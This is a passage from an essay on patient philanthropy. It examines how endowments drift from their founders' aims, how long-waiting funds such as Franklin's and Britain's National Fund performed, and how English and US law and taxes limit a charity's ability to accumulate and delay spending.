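A charity can keep its money but stop doing what its founder intended. William of Wykeham, a wealthy bishop, founded New College, Oxford, in 1379. According to the college's official history, he mainly wanted people to pray for his soul. He provided for ten chaplains, three clerks and sixteen choristers, and ordered the college to keep them before anybody else if its income failed. *The Narrowing Circle* quotes the biologist Richard Dawkins, a fellow of the college, who reports that it now has one chaplain and no clerks, and offers two prayers a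 year for its founder.

Jones observes in *Pious Endowments in Medieval Christianity and Islam* that gifts for prayers and masses depended on a church that administered sacraments, whereas waqfs supported a much wider range of charities. Once England's Protestants had rejected purgatory, praying for the dead made little sense to the people in charge of the money. A fund whose purpose rests on a single doctrine is especially vulnerable to changes in belief.

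Survival rates understate drift. The independent researcher whose figures appear in the previous section compared the 0.5% drift rate for institutions with the rate at which nations cease to exist. A reader objected that nations and churches often last because they change, and that the US government of 2020, for example, has little in common with the one set up under the Articles of Confederation. Branwen mentions the Ford Foundation, which conservative critics accuse of drifting leftwards from its origins.

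Trammell was more optimistic when he spoke to Wiblin and colleagues. He thought the major religions had kept some of their broad features for thousands of years and that foundations such as Rockefeller's had stuck to their missions. But the Rockefeller Foundation dates only from 1913, and its mission, the well-being of humanity, is broad enough to cover almost any grant.

Another commenter proposed measuring drift by the share of a charity's resources that still serves the founders' mission after a century, and thought the yearly loss had always been above 2%. That would leave less than 13% after a century. Many of the religious groups that drifted already had written creeds and rules for choosing successors, so the commenter doubted that a patient fund could do far better with similar safeguards.

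### Charters that are too strict

A fund can also fail by following its founder's instructions too rigidly. ScotsCare, a 400-year-old London charity for poor Scots, has kept to its founder's instructions, but Wiblin suspected that it had more money than the city's poor Scots needed. He had also heard that a charity for war widows in one English village asked a court for permission to help other poor people, and the court told it to look harder for widows, but he was not sure the story was true.

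Waqf law created this problem for waqfs in general. Not even the founder could ordinarily change a waqf's mission, and a standard deed let managers revise its operating rules only once. If trade routes moved, a waqf that maintained a roadside inn for merchants could not support an inn on the new route. Its income would eventually pass to the poor, the fallback beneficiary of every waqf, but might do little good until then.

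Strict rules could encourage the abuses they were supposed to prevent. One eighteenth-century founder required his cash waqf to lend at exactly 10%, and only to merchants in the town of Amasya. In Bursa, managers borrowed from their own cash waqfs at the fixed rate, lent the money to moneylenders in Ankara and Istanbul at higher rates, and kept the difference. Kuran's source attributes the failure of so many cash waqfs to fixed interest rates, which suggests that a fund free to choose its investments could have a loss rate below their 1.6%.

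Branwen regards this as a trap because a loose charter lets later managers take over the fund, while a strict one can keep it faithful but make it useless. He underrates the possibility that later managers will have better values than the founder. Most people today would probably rather New College taught students than paid ten chaplains to pray for a bishop. A donor who is certain of being right should count the whole drift rate as a loss, but one who expects half of all changes in a fund's aims to be improvements should count only half of it, or 1% a year if the drift rate is 2%.

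### Funds set up to wait

Very few founders have told their trustees to let money grow for a century or more, and Trammell thinks there are too few cases to support a conclusion. Branwen replies that thousands of years of failed endowments are enough evidence.

Benjamin Franklin, who died in 1790, left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia for 200 years. By 1990 Boston had about $5 million and Philadelphia $2.3 million. According to figures quoted in the comments on *A Rational Altruist Punch in The Stomach*, the funds had grown 76-fold and 35-fold after inflation, or by 2.2% and 1.8% a year. Nobody seized either fund, but growth of 5% a year would have multiplied each about 17,000-fold.

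Franklin's instructions explain part of the shortfall. He wanted the cities to lend the money to young tradesmen at 5% interest and to spend most of it after the first hundred years. Only the remainder could compound for the second century, so the growth figures understate what the money earned. Philadelphia kept lending to local residents while Boston relied more on ordinary investments, which probably explains much of the gap between them. Boston's fund grew 0.4 percentage points a year faster and ended up twice as large.

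Another commenter compared the gifts with wages instead of prices. Relative to the pay of unskilled workers, £1,000 in Franklin's day was worth over $2 million in modern money. By that standard, the Philadelphia fund grew little faster than the incomes of the people it was meant to help, so under logarithmic utility, waiting two centuries gained very little.

Wellington Burt, a Michigan lumber magnate who died in 1919, made most of his descendants wait for his fortune. Branwen's reading list, the *‘perpetuities’ directory*, includes a news report that the heirs divided $100 million after 92 years. In his exchange with Trammell, Branwen said the estate had been worth about $400 million in modern money and so had lost 75% of its real value, or 1.5% a year. Yet *The Narrowing Circle* calls Burt a success who turned "his few millions" into $100 million.

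The two accounts cannot both be right. Consumer prices rose about 13-fold over the period, so the estate gained real value only if it started with less than about $8 million. Branwen's 75% loss implies a starting value of about $30 million. Even if the estate started with $5 million, it would have grown only about 0.5% a year in real terms, while money growing at the 6.6% long-run return on US shares would have grown about 360-fold.

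In the essay, Branwen blames family feuding, but in the later exchange he describes only minor payments and legal defeats, which would make poor investment the main cause. Any money that heirs won in court would also make the investment record look worse than it was. Burt's fund was a family trust, a type that Trammell excludes from his estimate, so it is weak evidence about charities. But like Franklin's funds, it shows that a fund can escape seizure and still earn far less than the market. Neither an annual loss rate nor a calculation that assumes market returns accounts for that risk.

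## What law and taxation allow a waiting fund to do

A government can hinder a waiting fund without seizing it. Its laws may void the original gift, stop trustees from saving income, force them to spend part of the assets each year, or tax what the fund earns. Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, reports the philosopher David Thorstad's much stronger claim that patient philanthropy is illegal in most Western democracies. Bouchard welcomes such laws because they limit the wealth and power foundations can build up.

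The essay *Are Billionaire Philanthropists Effective in Their Altruism?* cites Thorstad's point that some nineteenth-century governments restricted foundations because they were not democratically accountable. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Immortality for Foundations Can Pose Big Challenges in Shifting Times* likewise reports that many US states did not let individuals create foundations for most of that century. A New York court invalidated a $4 million trust that the politician Samuel Tilden had left for public libraries.

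Charities in the United States and in England and Wales may exist forever, and Founders Pledge has openly run a patient fund in Britain since 2021. The main legal obstacles to waiting are an English limit on saving income and an American minimum on spending, but a donor can avoid much of the effect of both.

### The rule against perpetuities

English courts developed this rule in the late seventeenth century to stop one generation from controlling the property of later ones. The American lawyer John Chipman Gray gave the classic formulation in 1886: no interest in property "is good unless it must vest, if at all," within 21 years of the death of someone alive when the interest was created. An interest vests when the owner's right to it no longer depends on an uncertain event.

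The Ministry of Justice's notes on the *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009* (2009) show how strict the old rule was. A will could leave money to the first of A's children to reach 21, because any child of A would do so within 21 years of A's death. A gift to the first of A's children to become a doctor was void unless one of them was already a doctor, because a child might qualify more than 21 years after A's death, however likely it was that one would qualify in time.

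The rule against perpetuities limits how long it can take for someone to become entitled to property, but not how long they can then wait to spend it. A donor who transfers money to a charity today satisfies the rule at once, even if the trustees wait 300 years to spend it, and a charitable trust can last indefinitely. A donor can break the rule by leaving money in private hands until some distant event, and only then to charity.

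The UK Parliament's *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009* relaxed the rule against perpetuities, which limits how far in the future a gift in trust can take effect. It set a single period of 125 years for new trusts in England and Wales, and a gift that might take effect too late remains valid until it is clear that it will. Transfers from one charity to another are exempt. In the United States, Cronan (2023) notes in *And the Heirs of His Trust Corpus* that many states have abolished the rule, so even a family can set up a trust with no end date.

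### The rule against accumulations

A patient fund gains little from being allowed to exist forever if it must spend its income as it arrives. English law has restricted the saving of trust income since 1800 because of the will of Peter Thellusson, a rich London merchant who died in 1797. He told his trustees to keep adding the income of his estate to the capital, so that no descendant alive at his death would benefit. The Ministry of Justice records the fear that unlimited accumulation could concentrate enough private wealth to threaten the power of the Crown. The courts upheld the will, but Parliament restricted accumulation under later wills. By the time Thellusson's accumulation ended in the 1850s, lawsuits and mismanagement had left a comparatively small fortune.

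The 2009 Act lifted the restriction on accumulating income from private trusts, since the 125-year period already limits how long most of them can save. Charitable trusts have no such limit, so Parliament kept a restriction on how long they can accumulate income. Under section 14, a charitable trust's duty or power to accumulate income lapses after 21 years, and the income must then go to the trust's purposes. The founder can choose his or her own death as the end point instead, and a court or the Charity Commission, which regulates charities, can authorize a longer period.

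This is the closest English law comes to the ban that Bouchard describes, but a fund can still grow substantially under it. The limit applies to income, and trust law normally counts a rise in share prices as capital, which trustees may keep. Suppose a fund earns 5% a year after inflation, of which two percentage points are dividends. If it saves everything for 21 years and then spends only its dividends, $1 million grows to about $29 million in a century, compared with $131 million if it never spends anything.

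Trustees may also keep some income as a reserve for running the charity, which the Ministry of Justice distinguishes from accumulation. Section 14 covers only property held on trust, so it appears not to apply to a charity set up as a company, which owns its assets outright. If the section applies to the Patient Philanthropy Fund, a trust created in 2021, the fund's power to save its dividends would end around 2042.

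American courts are generally more flexible and ask whether an accumulation for charity is reasonable. Jonathan Holdeen, a New York lawyer, tested this standard from the 1940s onwards with a series of trusts that were to save most of their income for 500 to 1,000 years. The money would then go to Pennsylvania, which Holdeen hoped could abolish its taxes. At a 5% return, one dollar grows to about $39 billion in 500 years.

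In the 1970s Pennsylvania's courts struck out the accumulation as unreasonable and directed the income to the Unitarian church, which Holdeen had named as a minor beneficiary. The trusts survived, so the money stayed with charity. Benjamin Franklin's gift to Philadelphia, in the same state, ran for its full 200 years. Under a test of reasonableness, a donor cannot be sure how long a fund may accumulate income, but one or two centuries looks much safer than five.

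### Britain's National Fund

Gaspard Farrer, a retired partner of Barings bank, wanted to pay off Britain's national debt, but would give money only if Parliament first changed the law. In 1927 it passed an Act allowing long accumulations for this purpose. In 1928 Farrer anonymously gave about £500,000 to a trust that would grow until it could pay off the debt, alone or with other money. Winston Churchill, then chancellor of the exchequer, announced the gift and hoped others would copy it. Zacaroli (2022) recounts this history in *HM Attorney General v Zedra Fiduciary Services (UK) Ltd*, the High Court judgment that decided what would happen to the fund.

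Few did. The largest later gift was more than £400,000 from Lord Dalziel, who died in 1935. According to the first judgment in the case, published by the National Archives, nobody has contributed since 1982. By 2021 the fund held about £600 million. If the smaller gifts are ignored, it had grown by about 7.4% a year before inflation, or probably a little under 3% after inflation.

The national debt had meanwhile risen from about £7.5 billion to £2,278 billion. The fund's share of it rose from 0.007% to 0.026%, but at that pace the fund would have needed more than another 500 years to reach its goal. Zacaroli found in 2020 that there was no practical possibility that it would ever do so. English law lets a court redirect a charity's money to a similar purpose when the original one has become impossible or ineffective, and the parties then argued about what that purpose should be.

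The trustee proposed a new body to support charities across the United Kingdom, and argued that Farrer had wanted to benefit future generations. The Attorney General wanted to use the money to reduce the national debt immediately. Zacaroli chose debt reduction, and the Court of Appeal agreed in November 2023. Civil Society's *Appeal to redistribute National Fund's £600m to charities fails* quotes the Court of Appeal's finding that Farrer had never intended "to establish a permanent endowment fund for general charitable purposes".

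Farrer had asked for the charity's savings to reduce the government's debt, so a government lawyer asking a court to use them that way was not expropriation, though it may look like it. The fund did well compared with the failures in the previous section. It outlived Barings, which collapsed in 1995, and survived a claim by the donor's heirs. It was vulnerable because it was waiting for one event that a court could declare impossible. A fund with a broader purpose, such as helping whoever needs it most, would give a court much less reason to intervene.

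### The US payout requirement

In the 1960s Congress considered limiting foundations' lifespans to 40 years. The Tax Reform Act of 1969 let them last indefinitely instead, but required them to spend a minimum each year, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Now or Forever*. Universities and community foundations could still decide how much of their endowments to spend.

Section 4942 of the US tax code requires a private foundation to pay out 5% of the value of its investments for each year by the end of the following year. Reasonable administrative costs count towards the total. A foundation that falls short owes a tax of 30% of the shortfall, and a further 100% of whatever it still has not paid out after that. *Philanthropy's best-kept secret* (Arcot, 2026) puts the combined assets of the 50 largest private foundations at more than $535 billion, so their minimum payout is about $27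 billion a year.

At a 5% real return, this rule stops a fund from growing. Its assets change by a factor of 1.05 × 0.95, or 0.9975, each year, so $1 million becomes about $780,000 after a century. At the 4.2% return that the *Global Investment Returns Yearbook* projects for world shares, only about $360,000 would remain. Even at the 6.6% that US shares have earned since 1900, the fund would reach just $3.5 million.

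The rest of the tax system favours waiting. Galle (2021) argues in *The Quick (Spending) and the Dead* that American law strongly encourages charities to save, because donors deduct their gifts immediately and the charity's earnings go largely untaxed for as long as it holds the money. Congress therefore requires foundations to spend a minimum amount but subsidizes saving the rest, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that patient philanthropy is illegal.

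Most charitable trusts that a patient donor would want are subject to the 5% payout requirement, although Trammell has suggested that charitable trusts escape it. Section 4947 of the tax code applies the private foundation rules to a trust devoted entirely to charity if anyone has taken a charitable deduction for money put into it, unless the trust qualifies as a public charity. A donor could forgo the deduction, but the trust would then pay income tax much as a private trust does. Trusts that divide their benefits between charity and private individuals are exempt from the payout requirement, but they have to pay those individuals too.

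### Donor-advised funds and other countries

A donor-advised fund makes waiting easier. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a 2026 discussion, criticizes these accounts because they have no annual payout requirement and because the charities that run them earn fees on the money they hold, which gives them a reason to keep it invested. Both features suit a donor who wants to wait, but the donor gives up control, since the charity legally owns the money and the donor can only recommend grants. A fee of 0.5% a year would also reduce growth as much as Trammell's estimated risk of loss.

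*The True Cost of Billionaire Philanthropy* (2026) points out that a private foundation can meet its payout requirement with grants to donor-advised funds, where the money can remain unspent. A commenter on Bouchard's post described another gap. An organization can avoid the rules for private foundations by drawing enough of its support from the public, and a gift that one rich person routes through a donor-advised fund counts as public support. The commenter would close this gap but saw no inconsistency in using it until Congress does.

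In 2021 Senators Angus King and Charles Grassley proposed a bill that would have let donors keep their immediate income tax deduction only if the money left their donor-advised fund within 15 years. Donors willing to postpone the deduction could have taken up to 50 years. The bill would also have stopped foundations from meeting their payout requirement by putting money in these funds. It did not pass, but a similar law would remove the simplest way to wait a century in the United States before spending the money.

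Canada's rule resembles the American one but covers registered charities generally. Since 2023 they have had to spend, each year, 3.5% of the first C$1 million of property they do not use in their own work and 5% of the rest. Germany regulates income instead, and its charities must normally spend what they receive within the two years after the year they receive it, though they may add up to a third of their investment surplus to reserves. The table compares four vehicles, again assuming a 5% real return that includes two percentage points of dividends.

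| Vehicle | Required spending | $1 million after 100 years, if nothing goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| US donor-advised fund | None | $131 million, before fees |
| German foundation | Two-thirds of dividends | about $37 million |
| Charitable trust in England and Wales | All dividends after 21 years | about $29 million |
| US private foundation | 5% of assets a year | about $0.8 million |

### What forced spending costs

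Money that a foundation has to spend still goes to charity, so the payout requirement is less destructive than a high annual loss rate, even though the two look alike in the last column. The only loss is the difference between what a rushed grant achieves and what a well-timed one would have achieved. Carl Shulman replies that this difference may be large, because a fund that must spend in haste will spend less effectively.

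As a rough calculation, suppose a fund would like to spend 0.5% a year, the share that the Ramsey rule suggests at Trammell's loss rate, but the law requires it to spend 5%. If the extra 4.5% does half as much good as it would with better timing, the requirement is equivalent to a 2.25% annual loss. Adding the 0.5% risk of actual loss gives about 2.75%, just under the 2.9% limit for a fund whose recipients' incomes grow at 2%. If the extra spending does 80% as much good, the equivalent loss from the requirement is only 0.9%.

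A fund that supports well-tested global health charities probably loses little when the law forces it to make grants. A fund saving for a rare emergency, or for research that nobody yet knows how to do well, loses more. Such a fund has good reason to use a donor-advised fund or to set itself up outside the United States.

Foundations can also face pressure to spend more without a change in the law. In a paper for the MacArthur Foundation, Mintz and Hagle write that deep cuts in US federal spending revived calls for foundations to exceed the 5% minimum, and that some, including MacArthur, did so. These demands arise in crises, and a fund saving for a worse crisis will find them hard to refuse.

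### Taxes on large endowments

In July 2025 Congress replaced the flat 1.4% tax on the investment income of rich private universities with rates that rise with the size of the endowment per student. The rate is still 1.4% for endowments worth between $500,000 and $750,000 per student, but it rises to 4% for those worth up to $2 million and 8% above that. The new rates apply to tax years that begin after 2025, so most of the affected universities entered their first year under them in July 2026. Colleges with fewer than 3,000 tuition-paying students are exempt.

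The House of Representatives had voted for much higher taxes, including a top rate of 21% for universities and a graduated tax on private foundations. Foundations now pay 1.39% of their investment income, whatever their size. The House bill would have raised that rate to 2.78% for foundations with at least $50 million in assets, 5% from $250 million and 10% from $5 billion. The Senate removed the graduated tax, and it did not become law.

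These taxes are partial losses, which the usual calculation tends to leave out. If a fund earns 7.5% a year before inflation and realizes all its gains, an 8% tax on that income takes 0.6% of its assets each year, slightly more than Trammell's total allowance for value drift and expropriation. The proposed 10% rate would have taken 0.75%.

The episode partly supports Branwen's view that wealth attracts attempts to take it. The university tax depends on wealth per student, so a large university can pay a lower rate than a smaller one with more wealth per student. The foundation tax fit this view better because its rates rose with total assets, but it did not pass. Even if it had, the yearly cost would have been only about 0.65 percentage points higher for a foundation with $5 billion than for one with less than $50 million. The invented example in the previous section assumed that risk would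 rise about three times as steeply with size.

Trammell commented on the post that his argument is compatible with a significant yearly risk of expropriation, since it implies only that giving at some future date is probably better than giving today. Bouchard answered that if patient funds grew as large as simple extrapolation implies, the chance that even countries like England would outlaw them is about 100%. Trammell replied that such considerations might outweigh his central point about people's impatience, but probably don't.

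Legislators alarmed by private accumulation have so far chosen milder measures than expropriation. In 1800 Parliament restricted new trusts and left Thellusson's existing trust in place. In 1969 Congress rejected a 40-year limit on foundations and required a minimum payout instead, and in 2025 it taxed the richest universities' income but not their capital. None of these legislatures, however, faced a fund that owned a large share of the national economy.
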